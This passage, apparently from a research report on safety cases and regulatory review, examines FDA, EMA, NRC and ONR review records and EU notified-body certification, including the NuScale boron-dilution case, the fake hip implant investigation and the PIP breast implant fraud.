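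The FDA can refuse to begin a full review if an application is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such refusals from 2008 to 2017, in which the FDA gave 644 reasons. The companies publicly disclosed 35 of those reasons, and none released a full letter.

In July 2025 the FDA began to publish its complete response letters, arguing that secrecy had let companies misrepresent its decisions and led others to repeat mistakes. The first release contained about 200 letters, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, reports that the FDA added 89 more in September and announced that it would release new letters as it issued them. Researchers who want to measure how companies correct their submissions can now read the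 reviewers' letters, but still not the first submissions or the companies' replies.

### What reviewers find in the files

Most medical devices that need the FDA's clearance reach the American market by a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a narrower argument than a full case for safety. If the submission is inadequate, the FDA's reviewers send the company a letter listing the deficiencies and pause the review until it replies. In Europe, a notified body that the manufacturer pays would examine many such devices.

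The FDA's *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program* examined 100 of these letters from September 2010. In 83 of them, the FDA cited at least one basic quality failure. In 52 cases the manufacturer had not described the device adequately, and in 22 it had described the device or its use inconsistently. Fourteen submissions included none of the clinical data required for their type of device, and eight included no performance testing.

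These faults are more elementary than the broken inferences that Greenwell and colleagues found in published safety cases. A reviewer cannot judge whether the evidence supports a claim until the manufacturer has explained what the device is and what it is for. The FDA deliberately defined poor quality narrowly, excluding testing that was present but inadequate. Inadequate testing also appeared in 52 of the 100 submissions, and it bears more directly on technical quality as this report defines it.

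The 83 per cent figure applies only to submissions that drew a letter. The FDA sent letters in response to 575 of the 727 submissions it received in the relevant period, or 79 per cent. If the sample was representative, about two-thirds of all submissions had at least one of these basic faults, even assuming that those without a letter had none.

The FDA was also judging its own work, while reports sponsored by the device industry were blaming its reviewers for delays. The staff who classified the letters worked for the agency, though they had not reviewed the sampled submissions. They did find inappropriate requests in eight of the 100 letters, such as demands for unnecessary tests or for data that a standard form was meant to replace. But they looked for these only among requests that were new for that type of device, so they may have missed pointless requests that reviewers made every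 time.

The FDA examined 134 submissions in which reviewers had found faults and sent the company at least two letters. In 66 per cent of them, the company had neither fully addressed the first letter nor justified the omission. In 63 per cent, the company's reply raised a new issue. The FDA blamed its own reviewers in only six cases, where they asked a question in the second letter that they should have asked in the first.

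In 18 of the 134 submissions, a reviewer's first letter asked for evidence, and the test results the company sent back pointed to a problem with the device's design or function. In another 16, the company had performed the testing incorrectly. Review changed the evidence behind the companies' arguments in these cases, but they come from an unusually troubled set of submissions, and the FDA did not estimate how many of the problems the companies would have found by themselves.

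The prospect of review had done strikingly little to improve the weakest submissions, even though the manufacturers knew that sceptical reviewers would read them and many could consult published guidance on what to include. This may be because a deficiency letter only delayed them, so a company could submit a rough draft and let the FDA's staff find the gaps. The disclosure models in the previous section assume that omitting information carries a heavy penalty, but here the usual penalty was a letter asking for it.

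Drug companies have more at stake in each application, and the faults in their applications are more sophisticated. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for entirely new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the companies resubmitted them. The median delay for those 71 was 435 days.

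Many of the 151 initial failures had problems that began years before the application. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose. In 20 the company had chosen a measure of success that did not show a meaningful benefit. For example, some trials measured patients too early, and some cancer trials showed a delay in the disease's progress but no gain in survival. Eleven drugs failed because the company had tested them on people unlike those who would take them. To close these gaps between evidence and claim, the companies needed different trials rather than better-written applications.

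The FDA approved about half of the drugs on first review and about a quarter after a refusal. About a quarter still had no approval by mid-2013. The split between drugs approved after a refusal and drugs still unapproved doesn't cleanly separate correction from screening. Companies may also have fixed problems during a successful first review, or prevented them by planning for the FDA's questions, and some of the unapproved drugs may have been useful products with poor evidence.

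Safety objections were easier to overcome than doubts about whether a drug worked. Among drugs whose safety was questioned but not their effectiveness, 24 of 39 eventually won approval, compared with 15 of 48 where effectiveness was questioned but not safety. Sacks and colleagues suggest that companies could sometimes address a safety problem with warnings on the label or a programme to manage the risk. This can improve the argument without new evidence about the drug, because the company now claims only that the drug is acceptable for certain patients under certain precautions. But in 11 of the failed applications, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and none of those drugs won approval during the study.

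European records show more of this screening. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) covers 330 applications that companies withdrew from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) between 2006 and 2024, including 86 for changes to drugs already on sale. In 288 (87 per cent), the agency's committee was not convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common objection. Companies can withdraw at any point before the final decision, so counting only refusals would miss most of these cases. Some companies withdrew for other reasons, and 16 did so even though the committee had recommended approval.

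### Does it help to follow the regulator's advice?

A deficiency letter comes too late to fix a badly designed trial, so regulators also offer advice beforehand. Companies can ask the EMA whether a planned trial would produce the right kind of evidence. They don't have to follow the advice, so researchers can compare companies that follow it with those that don't.

Hofer, Jakobsson and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, studied 118 applications from 2008 to 2012 by companies that had received the agency's advice. They checked whether each company had followed the advice on the main measure of effectiveness, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. Of the 88 applications that complied, 74 (84 per cent) succeeded, compared with 13 of the 30 that did not comply (43 per cent).

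The researchers also recorded what the EMA had thought of each company's original plan. It had found two-thirds of the plans inadequate.

| Original trial design | What the company did | Applications | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to it | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Inadequate | Changed it as advised | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Inadequate | Did not follow the advice | 29 | 12 (41%) |

(One further company abandoned an acceptable design and still succeeded. The rows for companies that complied add up to 75 successes, one more than the published total.)

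Companies that repaired a poor design did as well as those that had started with a good one. This is some of the best evidence in medicine that a regulator can improve an argument as well as reject it, because every company in the last two rows began with a plan that the EMA considered inadequate. But the companies chose whether to follow the EMA's advice, and better companies may have been more likely to follow it.

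Company size may explain part of the link between following regulators' advice and winning approval. Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, reported that larger companies ask for advice more often and follow it more often, and that company size itself predicts success. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, medium-sized and large companies won a favourable opinion for 93 per cent of their applications and small companies for 40 per cent, although small companies submitted only about ten. A small company may ignore advice because it can't afford the larger trial that the EMA wants, and its application may have other weaknesses for the same reason.

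Companies that ignored advice about clinical trial design seem to have been weaker all round. In its reviews, the EMA raised an average of 4.25 major objections about manufacturing quality and pre-clinical work with these companies, compared with 1.64 for those that had followed the advice. The differences were smaller for clinical effectiveness (3.91 and 2.66) and clinical safety (1.42 and 0.86). Advice about trial design should have little effect on how well a company manufactures its drug or tests it on animals, so following the advice does not seem to explain the whole difference between the two groups.

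Comparing applications with and without advice supports the same conclusion. Of the 143 applications in the same period whose makers had sought relevant advice, 106 succeeded (74 per cent). By subtraction, 62 of the other 89 succeeded (70 per cent). If advice had raised a typical applicant's chances by anything like 40 percentage points, the gap should have been wider. However, makers may have sought advice because their drugs were harder to test, which would hide some of the benefit.

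Aronsson's earlier analysis, *EMEA performance indicators*, tried to separate these influences statistically, using data on 148 applications to the EMA (then called the EMEA). After he allowed for company size and a rating of the clinical evidence, the odds of success were still about 9.6 times as high for applications that complied with advice as for the rest. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 78, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. An advantage this large after adjustment is puzzling, because if advice helps by producing better clinical evidence, adjusting for the quality of that evidence should remove much of the benefit. Some of what remains may reflect other strengths of the companies that complied.

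It may also reflect a point of view shared by the advisers and the EMA's committee. Regnström explains that the advice sets out the standards the committee will later apply, and that some of the people who prepare the advice also sit on the committee. A company that follows the advice is therefore likely to satisfy the committee, whether or not an independent scientist would find its evidence stronger. To find out whether the evidence improves, outsiders would have to grade the original and revised trial plans without knowing which was which.

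Together, these checks suggest that following advice helps, but by much less than the raw gap of 41 points. A cleaner comparison is becoming harder to make. *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* reports that 92 per cent of the cancer drug applications in a recent five-year review had received scientific advice, which leaves very few companies without it for comparison.

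Some companies ignore a regulator's free advice even when doing so is likely to get their application refused. Chahal and colleagues found that in 27 of the 103 letters refusing to begin a review, the FDA noted earlier advice or requests that the company had not followed, most often about the design of clinical trials. After the refusals, companies revised and resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, and 38 had won approval when the study ended. Four companies instead insisted on a full review of the original application, and all four failed. Another 37 applications had not been resubmitted after a median of about six years. Companies have more reason to spend money on revisions when a drug is promising, so the higher approval rate among revised applications may partly reflect better drugs.

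### Safety cases for infusion pumps

Drug applications and 510(k) submissions contain claims and evidence, but applicants do not have to explain step by step how the evidence supports the claims, so none of the documents discussed so far was strictly a safety case. The closest medical experiment with that format involved infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to patients at a controlled rate. After many reports of injuries and deaths, the FDA asked manufacturers in 2010 to include an assurance case, its term for a safety case, in their 510(k) submissions. A pilot covered 30 submissions between 2010 and 2012.

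All 30 pumps would have needed the FDA's clearance anyway, so the pilot could test a way of presenting an argument to a regulator, but not the effect of having a regulator. Faster decisions or fewer letters from reviewers would show that the new format had made their work easier, but not that the arguments were sounder, since a well-organised document can also help a bad argument pass review.

An early complaint was that the assurance cases were inadequate. This may mean that the requirement had produced only paperwork, a danger Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". A manufacturer that must write an assurance case for a finished pump has an incentive to arrange its existing test reports under a few reassuring claims. But the complaint could also mean that the format was working. Under the usual procedure, a manufacturer could submit test results without explaining why they were enough,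 and a reviewer might never notice the omission. When the manufacturer has to write the explanation down, a reviewer can see if it is poor and ask for a better one.

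## What do nuclear licensing reviews find in applicants' safety cases?

Nuclear regulators publish more of their exchanges with applicants than drug regulators do, including successive versions of the safety argument, the reviewers' questions and sometimes a reviewer's dissent. Although some commercial details stay secret, an outsider can often trace a flaw from the original claim to the final design.

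### How the reviews work

A company that wants to sell a reactor design in the United States can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify it before anyone chooses a site. The application includes a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a British safety case. The report describes the plant, analyzes the accidents the plant must survive and estimates the chance of worse ones. If NRC staff cannot tell whether the evidence is good enough, they send the company a request for additional information, which is similar to the FDA's deficiency letter. They also audit calculations and test records that the company keeps in its own files.

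The staff then write a safety evaluation report that lists open items, and later a version with none. A second group of reviewers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reads both the application and the staff's evaluation. The committee is established by law and is independent of the staff. It advises the NRC's commissioners but cannot veto a design.

Britain's equivalent is Generic Design Assessment, which ONR and the Environment Agency have run since 2007. The vendor submits a safety case before construction, and inspectors examine a sample of it. They raise a Regulatory Issue if they find a serious problem. They can also grant interim approval and list the issues the vendor must resolve before final approval, as the Environment Agency did for the UK EPR reactor in 2011. Inspectors leave remaining matters, called Assessment Findings, to the company that builds the plant.

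### Boron in the NuScale reactor

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. In an emergency, valves open and the core's heat boils the water around it. The steam condenses on the cold steel containment around the reactor vessel, and the water runs back in. The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction from restarting.

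NuScale (2020) argued in a presentation to the NRC that its reactor did not need a second system to keep it shut down over the long term, citing the strength of its control rods and the natural redistribution of boron, which mostly stays in the core when water boils. It also estimated the chance of core damage at about 3 in 10 billion a year for each reactor, more than 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

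But if boron stays in the core, the water that condenses from steam elsewhere contains almost none. This water collects in the downcomer, the space through which coolant returns to the bottom of the core. A disturbance could then push it into the core, where it could restart the chain reaction and damage the fuel.

The NRC's staff asked NuScale about boron and audited its calculations in October 2019. According to the NRC's timetable, they finished an evaluation with no open items that December. The committee then raised the downcomer problem, and on 27 February 2020 NuScale wrote an internal report on what it had missed. Without the committee's review, the staff might have approved the design with this gap in its safety argument.

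Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer who refused to endorse parts of the staff's evaluation, traced the error to an early stage of the design. In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, Lu (2020) wrote that NuScale missed boron dilution when it listed and ranked the physical effects that matter in an accident, so its accident analyses and risk estimate missed it too. In the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, Lu's supervisor disputed much of the dissent but agreed that NuScale had identified the problem late.

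ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020) reported that NuScale could not yet substantiate its large safety margins, and that the committee could reach no final conclusion on the design until the company resolved the problem of boron loss in the downcomer. NuScale added holes to the design of the riser, which separates the water rising from the core from the downcomer, so that borated water could mix through. It also changed the conditions that trigger the emergency valves. These changes worked until the valves opened. The water level then fell below the holes, and in some accidents the downcomer could lose too much boron within a few hours.

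Lu's preliminary calculations suggested that operators trying to refill the reactor could sweep diluted water through the whole core in under a minute. Lu estimated the yearly risk by multiplying three figures:

- the chance of an accident that opens the valves, at least 1 in 1,000
- the share of the fuel cycle in which dilution could cause a power surge, about a third
- the chance that operators start the wrong system, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100

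The product is between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000. Lu gave an upper figure of about 1 in 30,000, which would require the valves to open about once every hundred years. All of these estimates are within the NRC's benchmark, but even the lowest is roughly 1,000 times NuScale's figure for core damage from all the accidents it had counted. Lu therefore found a serious fault in the company's argument but did not show that the reactor would miss the benchmark.

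The supervisor replied that starting those systems would take several deliberate mistakes, so the scenario fell outside the standard accident analysis. NRC researchers had studied the scenario for the risk assessment and considered the necessary circumstances highly unlikely. The staff concluded that NuScale did not need to add boron dilution to its risk model.

The *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), supported certification but asked for a stronger technical basis for the recovery plan and an updated risk model when someone applied to build a plant. One member, José March-Leuba, listed three scenarios that he believed nobody had fully analysed. His *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) recommended that the NRC issue no licence to build and operate the reactor until someone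 had fully analysed them. In November, ACRS (2020) formally disagreed with the NRC staff's response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron. The committee had improved the design and exposed a gap in the safety argument, but it left a future applicant to close it.

NuScale later submitted a more powerful version of the reactor, with more holes in the riser and baskets in the containment holding boron that dissolves into the returning water. In 2020, Lu had suggested a passive system for adding boron. The company also dropped its request for an exemption from a rule on controlling the chain reaction. It had needed the exemption because the earlier design could briefly return to low power after shutdown.

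The committee attributed the boron changes to concerns from the first review in ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). It described how NuScale had dealt with that problem and three others it had left open in 2020:

| Concern in 2020 | Change to the plant | Change to the evidence or operating rules |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted water could restart the chain reaction | More riser holes, boron baskets | New analysis of boron mixing, which NRC staff checked with their own simulations |
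| Emergency valves might not stay reliable | None specific to this concern | NuScale completed the valve tests |
| Unstable flow could wear out steam generator tubes | Some design adjustments | Operators must limit time in unstable conditions and inspect the tubes |
| Monitoring gas after an accident could cause a leak | A device that removes oxygen without power | NuScale requested an exemption from the monitoring rule |

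The steam generators can still develop unstable flow, but NuScale now argues that operators can keep the damage within limits. This claim is more modest and easier to check. The committee also noted that the calculated margin against restarting the chain reaction was small, and asked NuScale to quantify the cautious assumptions behind it.

The committee called NuScale's second application complete and well documented, and supported by validated methods and extensive tests. It was a marked improvement on the company's first application to the same regulator. Review was probably not the only cause, because NuScale also had several more years to finish its tests. But the company likely would not have added the boron baskets without the review.

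### The AP1000 shield building

In May 2007, Westinghouse applied to amend the certified design of its AP1000 reactor. One proposed change was to build part of the shield building, which surrounds the reactor's containment, from prefabricated modules of steel and concrete. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the shield building protects the containment from severe weather, blocks radiation and holds up a tank of emergency cooling water.

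Westinghouse claimed its design method showed the wall could carry the necessary loads. NRC staff doubted the method was reliable for this kind of wall. After a meeting in March 2009, Westinghouse listed the evidence it needed to supply, including test data on walls that bear vertical loads while an earthquake pushes them sideways. The company sent a full report in August. In October, the NRC replied that Westinghouse needed to modify parts of the building before the staff could find that the building met the rules.

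An NRC official said in the agency's press release that the staff had been raising their questions with Westinghouse since October 2008. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the staff wanted either a confirmation test or an analysis method that had been checked against real results.

In a letter accompanying its *Submittal of "Design Report for the AP 1000 Enhanced Shield Building"* (2010), Westinghouse told the NRC that it had modified the building's design and was running more tests and analyses. Unlike NuScale, which had overlooked a hazard, Westinghouse knew which loads mattered but had not shown that its method could predict how an unusual wall would respond to them.

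The new evidence did not persuade one reviewer, who objected to using a brittle module in the cylindrical wall. A brittle structure can break suddenly, without first bending enough to absorb the energy of an earthquake. NRC's *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (2010) contains the objection, the staff's response and the reviewer's rebuttal. The staff accepted the module despite the objection.

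Further checks found more problems after the NRC had proposed to certify the amended design. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC* reported new questions about the shield building and the peak containment pressure during an accident. The NRC issued its *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* in December 2011, four and a half years after Westinghouse applied. Reviewers had got Westinghouse to modify the wall and provide better evidence for it, but their approval still depended on a judgement that one of their colleagues rejected.

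### The control systems of the UK EPR

The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, a large reactor, for assessment in Britain. Its control and instrumentation systems measure conditions in the plant, run it day to day and shut it down if something goes wrong. The companies' safety case relied on several layers of these systems, with one meant to work if another failed.

That argument holds only if the layers do not fail together. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. But if one in ten of the first system's failures comes from a software fault that also disables the second, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. Adding another computer with the same fault would not prevent these shared failures.

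In April 2009, British regulators escalated the adequacy of the UK EPR's whole control and instrumentation architecture to a formal Regulatory Issue in a letter, the Joint Programme Office's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). ONR inspectors examined how independent the systems were of one another and whether they used sufficiently different technology.

EDF and AREVA added a backup, the Non-Computerised Safety System, which does not run on software. Their *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* covers how they planned to develop it. Adding the backup changed the plant itself and made the claim of independence more plausible, because a software fault could not directly disable the backup.

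EDF and AREVA also changed their documentation. *General architecture of the Instrumentation & Control systems* (2012) has a rewritten section on diversity and independence, a new section on reliability, and a table of each system's safety class and reliability. Such a revision improves the argument only if it lets a reviewer check whether the layers together are reliable enough.

According to ONR, regulators accepted 82 design changes that EDF and AREVA proposed across the whole reactor. Of these, 28 were settled by the end of the main assessment. The companies proposed the other 54 in their answers to the remaining formal issues, and control and instrumentation was one of the main areas improved. Some of the first 28 came from experience with EPR projects elsewhere, so the regulators' review did not prompt all 82. The count also does not show how much each change mattered.

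At the end of the main assessment, ONR found that changes still at an early stage of development lacked enough supporting documents. It also left important questions for the future operator to answer. In one finding, ONR required the operator to show that a French regulator's concern about old software test records did not undermine the claims for one of the computer platforms. A design can therefore pass this assessment before its safety argument is complete, provided that someone tracks what is missing and can stop the project if it is never supplied.

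### What happened when Oklo did not answer

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build and run a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application that June despite known gaps and created a two-step process to give the company time to fill them. The staff asked what the worst credible accident would be and which parts of the plant were essential to safety.

The NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora* lists responses from Oklo in October and December 2020, and the company sent more reports in July and October 2021. But the NRC concluded that Oklo had repeatedly failed to provide substantive information. It denied the application in January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it, and left the company free to apply again. Oklo told World Nuclear News (*NRC denies Oklo licence application*) that it wanted to continue working with the agency and that others could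 learn from the attempt.

Without a convincing account of Aurora's worst accident, the NRC staff could not judge which equipment had to work or how reliable it had to be. The denial did not establish that Aurora was dangerous, and a small reactor's worst accident may well be mild. In the terms of the first section, the NRC screened out this application without correcting it. If the agency had accepted Oklo's answers to keep the project moving, other applicants would have learned that they could leave hard questions unanswered.

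### What the questions cost

By May 2018, little more than a year into the NRC's review, NuScale was answering the agency's request for additional information number 445. Each request can contain several questions, and one about the regional climate contained five, according to the NRC's index. The final total would be a poor measure of scrutiny because a question about boron and a question about average temperatures would count equally.

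NuScale (2021) reported in a letter that the review took more than 250,000 hours of reviewers' time and that the company made about two million pages of documents available. The committee alone held about 40 meetings. NuScale said that preparing the application and getting it through review cost more than 500 million dollars.

NuScale probably spent most of that money on its own work rather than on regulatory fees, and it would have needed to do some of that work anyway to design a reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) gives NuScale's forecast of its NRC fees, including those for early discussions, as $67 million to $77 million. If the forecast was about right, the fees were roughly a seventh of the total.

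The institute, which represents the nuclear industry, also argued that the cost of certification reviews had more than quadrupled since the late 1990s. Its table supports a somewhat smaller rise. In 2017 dollars, the cost of completed reviews ranged from $24 million for a design the NRC certified in 1997 to $78 million for one certified in 2014. These reviews took about seven and a half to ten years. Two other reviews had cost more than $90 million each without producing a certificate by April 2015.

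NuScale mainly complained that it often gave in to the staff to avoid delay, even when its engineers saw no safety benefit. For example, the staff wanted details of the radiation shielding where pipes pass through a wall before the company had decided where the pipes would run. NuScale also objected to questions about accidents it considered almost impossible. It wanted a formal way to appeal the staff's positions, a numerical definition of a "credible" accident, and a narrower role for the committee. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) later also called for a change in the scope and depth of the committee's reviews.

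The NRC responded in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), admitting that reviewers did not always know how much their topic mattered to overall risk and that some topics may have received too much attention. But it pointed out that NuScale had applied before finishing important tests and designs. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or the evidence was incomplete. NuScale also missed its own 60-day target for about 30 per cent of its replies on the main application. The NRC rejected a new appeal process because applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

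A dispute over a valve in NuScale's reactor design offers evidence for both sides. The staff wanted NuScale to assume that the device that keeps its emergency valves from opening too early might fail. NuScale appealed to the commissioners, who told the staff in 2019 not to apply such rules strictly where safety did not require it. NuScale may have been right about the rule, but its tests of the valve system during the review led to numerous design changes.

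NuScale's proposal to stop asking about very unlikely accidents relied largely on its risk model for evidence that accidents were unlikely, but the model left out boron dilution. NuScale assessed that hazard separately after the committee objected, but the model still omitted it when the committee finished its review in July 2020. A reviewer who had used the model to decide what to ignore could have missed the omission. This is a good reason to search widely for missing hazards, but it does not justify every request for more detail about a hazard that everyone already understands.

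NuScale also devoted an appendix of its 2021 letter to arguing that the staff's concern about leaks from the combustible gas monitoring system was unnecessary. Its next design, however, added the oxygen-removing device and no longer needed the monitoring. NuScale may have made the change only to avoid another argument, but the committee had shared the staff's concern and thought the new design addressed it.

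### Faster reviews since 2025

The second NuScale review was much lighter. The committee concentrated on what had changed since the first design, held 70 per cent fewer meetings and wrote one letter instead of 28. NRC staff had also examined a draft of the application before NuScale submitted it. In November 2022, the NRC (2022) sent the company its significant observations, including some on the analysis of loss-of-coolant accidents, and advised it to consider them before choosing a submission date.

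This suggests that a regulator can ask fewer questions when an applicant has done more work beforehand. The committee finished its report on 21 May 2025, before the reforms, so they cannot explain the change. The example may not apply to unfamiliar reactors, because the reviewers here already knew the design and its weak points.

Two days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide applications to build and operate new reactors, and until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. It also required the NRC to cut the committee to the legal minimum and to focus its licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. When a lapse in federal funding later stopped the NRC's normal work, a notice on the NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design* listed activities under the order among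 those that would continue.

An 18-month limit on the first NuScale review would have expired in 2018, more than a year before the committee's objection led the company to investigate boron dilution. But a deadline might have made NuScale finish its tests before applying, or brought the committee in sooner. The NRC had already set a 21-month schedule for the construction permit review of Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor, which it credited to the quality of the application and the company's early discussions with the staff. Boron dilution would probably count as novel under the order's wording, but only once someone had noticed it, and the committee did so during a broad review.

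A second order, signed the same day, expanded another route to approval, in which the Department of Energy authorises certain test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. The order set up a pilot programme that aims to start at least three reactors by 4 July 2026. The department therefore has to judge developers' safety arguments while working towards a public target for starting their reactors.

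These arguments could also affect later commercial licences. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster path for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested, and not to revisit risks that those departments have already addressed. The NRC may still find a hazard that the department overlooked, but it will have less opportunity to challenge a weak argument that the department accepted about a known hazard.

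It is too early to judge how the NRC's new rules affect the depth of safety documents. The rules are due in November 2026, so a reactor application begun under them could not complete even an 18-month review by the end of that year. Shorter documents alone would not show a loss of depth, since NuScale's first application ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, and still left out boron dilution.

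## What happens when the developer pays the reviewer?

The FDA and the NRC are government agencies, and an applicant that dislikes their questions cannot go to another reviewer. A company that sells medical devices in the European Union often can, because it chooses and pays the notified body that certifies them.

### How a medical device gets its CE mark

The manufacturer first works out the device's risk class. Class I, the lowest, includes ordinary bandages and wheelchairs. The manufacturer may assess most Class I devices itself, declare that they meet the law and start selling them. Devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body, as the law firm CMS explains in *French PIP/TÜV decision*. Implants generally belong to the two highest classes, according to the House of Commons' *Regulation of medical implants*.

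Next, the manufacturer assembles its technical documentation, which contains the safety argument. It describes the design, lists the hazards and what the company did about them, and presents the tests and clinical evidence. The manufacturer also needs a quality system, which is a set of procedures for making sure that the devices it produces match the approved design.

The manufacturer then signs a contract with a notified body, which audits the quality system and, for the riskiest devices, also reviews the design file. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it anywhere in the EU. The notified body then returns for regular surveillance audits.

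National authorities appoint and control the notified bodies and monitor accidents and recalls, but they do not normally read a device's file before it goes on sale.

One certificate gives access to the whole market, so the most lenient certifier matters more than the average one. If 14 notified bodies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of rejecting a bad file, a manufacturer that tried them all in turn would have a 77 per cent chance of at least one approval. EU law forbids applying to two at once, and manufacturers must now disclose earlier refusals, but a manufacturer that knows which certifier is lenient needs to apply only once. British MPs, who were shocked to hear of this practice, called it "forum shopping" in the UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants*.

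### A certificate for a fictitious hip

In 2012, undercover reporters for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tried to get a nonexistent hip implant certified. They based the design on an all-metal hip that had already been recalled worldwide, and their dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, and the design still passed as acceptable for use in patients, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

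EVPU, a Slovakian notified body, gave the approval provisionally, according to *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic.

The certifiers competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. They charged between €2,750 and €50,000, plus fees for annual checks. Only a few said they would require a clinical study, although hips are among the riskiest devices. An employee of a Hungarian notified body said that clients rarely, if ever, failed. An official of the Czech notified body ITC said it was on the manufacturer's side and "not on the side of patients", though ITC later said it had followed the law. Cohen (2012) reported in *Manufacturers offered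 helping hand with EU approval* that a company in Seoul, which described itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body, offered to more or less guarantee that the hip would reach the European market.

Much of this was sales talk, and the reporters never obtained a final certificate. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, one of the certifiers, said its technical review would have caught the problem. Nobody sent the same dossier to the FDA, so the investigation cannot show that a government agency would have done better. But the certifiers that gave provisional approval accepted the argument even though the file contained evidence against the hip, and they did not need special expertise or inside information to find the flaw.

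### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to fill its breast implants with a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. PIP illegally used industrial silicone instead to save money. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after tens of thousands of women had received implants that were prone to rupture. ICIJ reports that more than 18,600 women in France alone had them removed.

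The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's design and quality system. It argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In the lawsuits that followed, French judges repeatedly noted that TÜV could simply have compared how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it produced. If a company buys enough gel for 10,000 implants and sells 50,000, the other 40,000 must contain something else.

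In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body, which certifies medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. It did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This gave certifiers an incentive to check fewer records, because they would then find less evidence that they had to act on.

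France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied this ruling in 2018. TÜV should have investigated further because it had said that it checked PIP's raw material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). In 2021, appeal judges ordered TÜV to pay damages because of the "obvious discrepancy" in the quantities, as DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) partly overturned an appeal ruling that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy during an audit in November 2004, more than five years before the scandal broke. In 2024, the Cour de cassation accepted that TÜV could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

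PIP's file described a safer product than the one PIP sold, so even a sceptical reader of the file could have missed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that a criminal court treated the certifier as one of PIP's victims. A government inspector who relied on paperwork might have done no better. The case is strong evidence that a reviewer has to compare the file with the product, but it offers little evidence about who should pay the reviewer.

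### Devices that reached Europe first

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) measured how often problems arose, which individual scandals cannot show, by following 309 new devices for the heart, bones and nervous system. Safety alerts or recalls affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27 per cent), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

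Recalls measure a product's safety, and only indirectly the quality of the argument for it. Companies may also take their more experimental devices to Europe first because approval is easier there, which would explain some of the gap. The two systems also had different standards of evidence. For novel, high-risk devices, the FDA typically wanted more evidence that the device worked than European law demanded at the time. A government agency applying the European standard might have approved many of the same devices.

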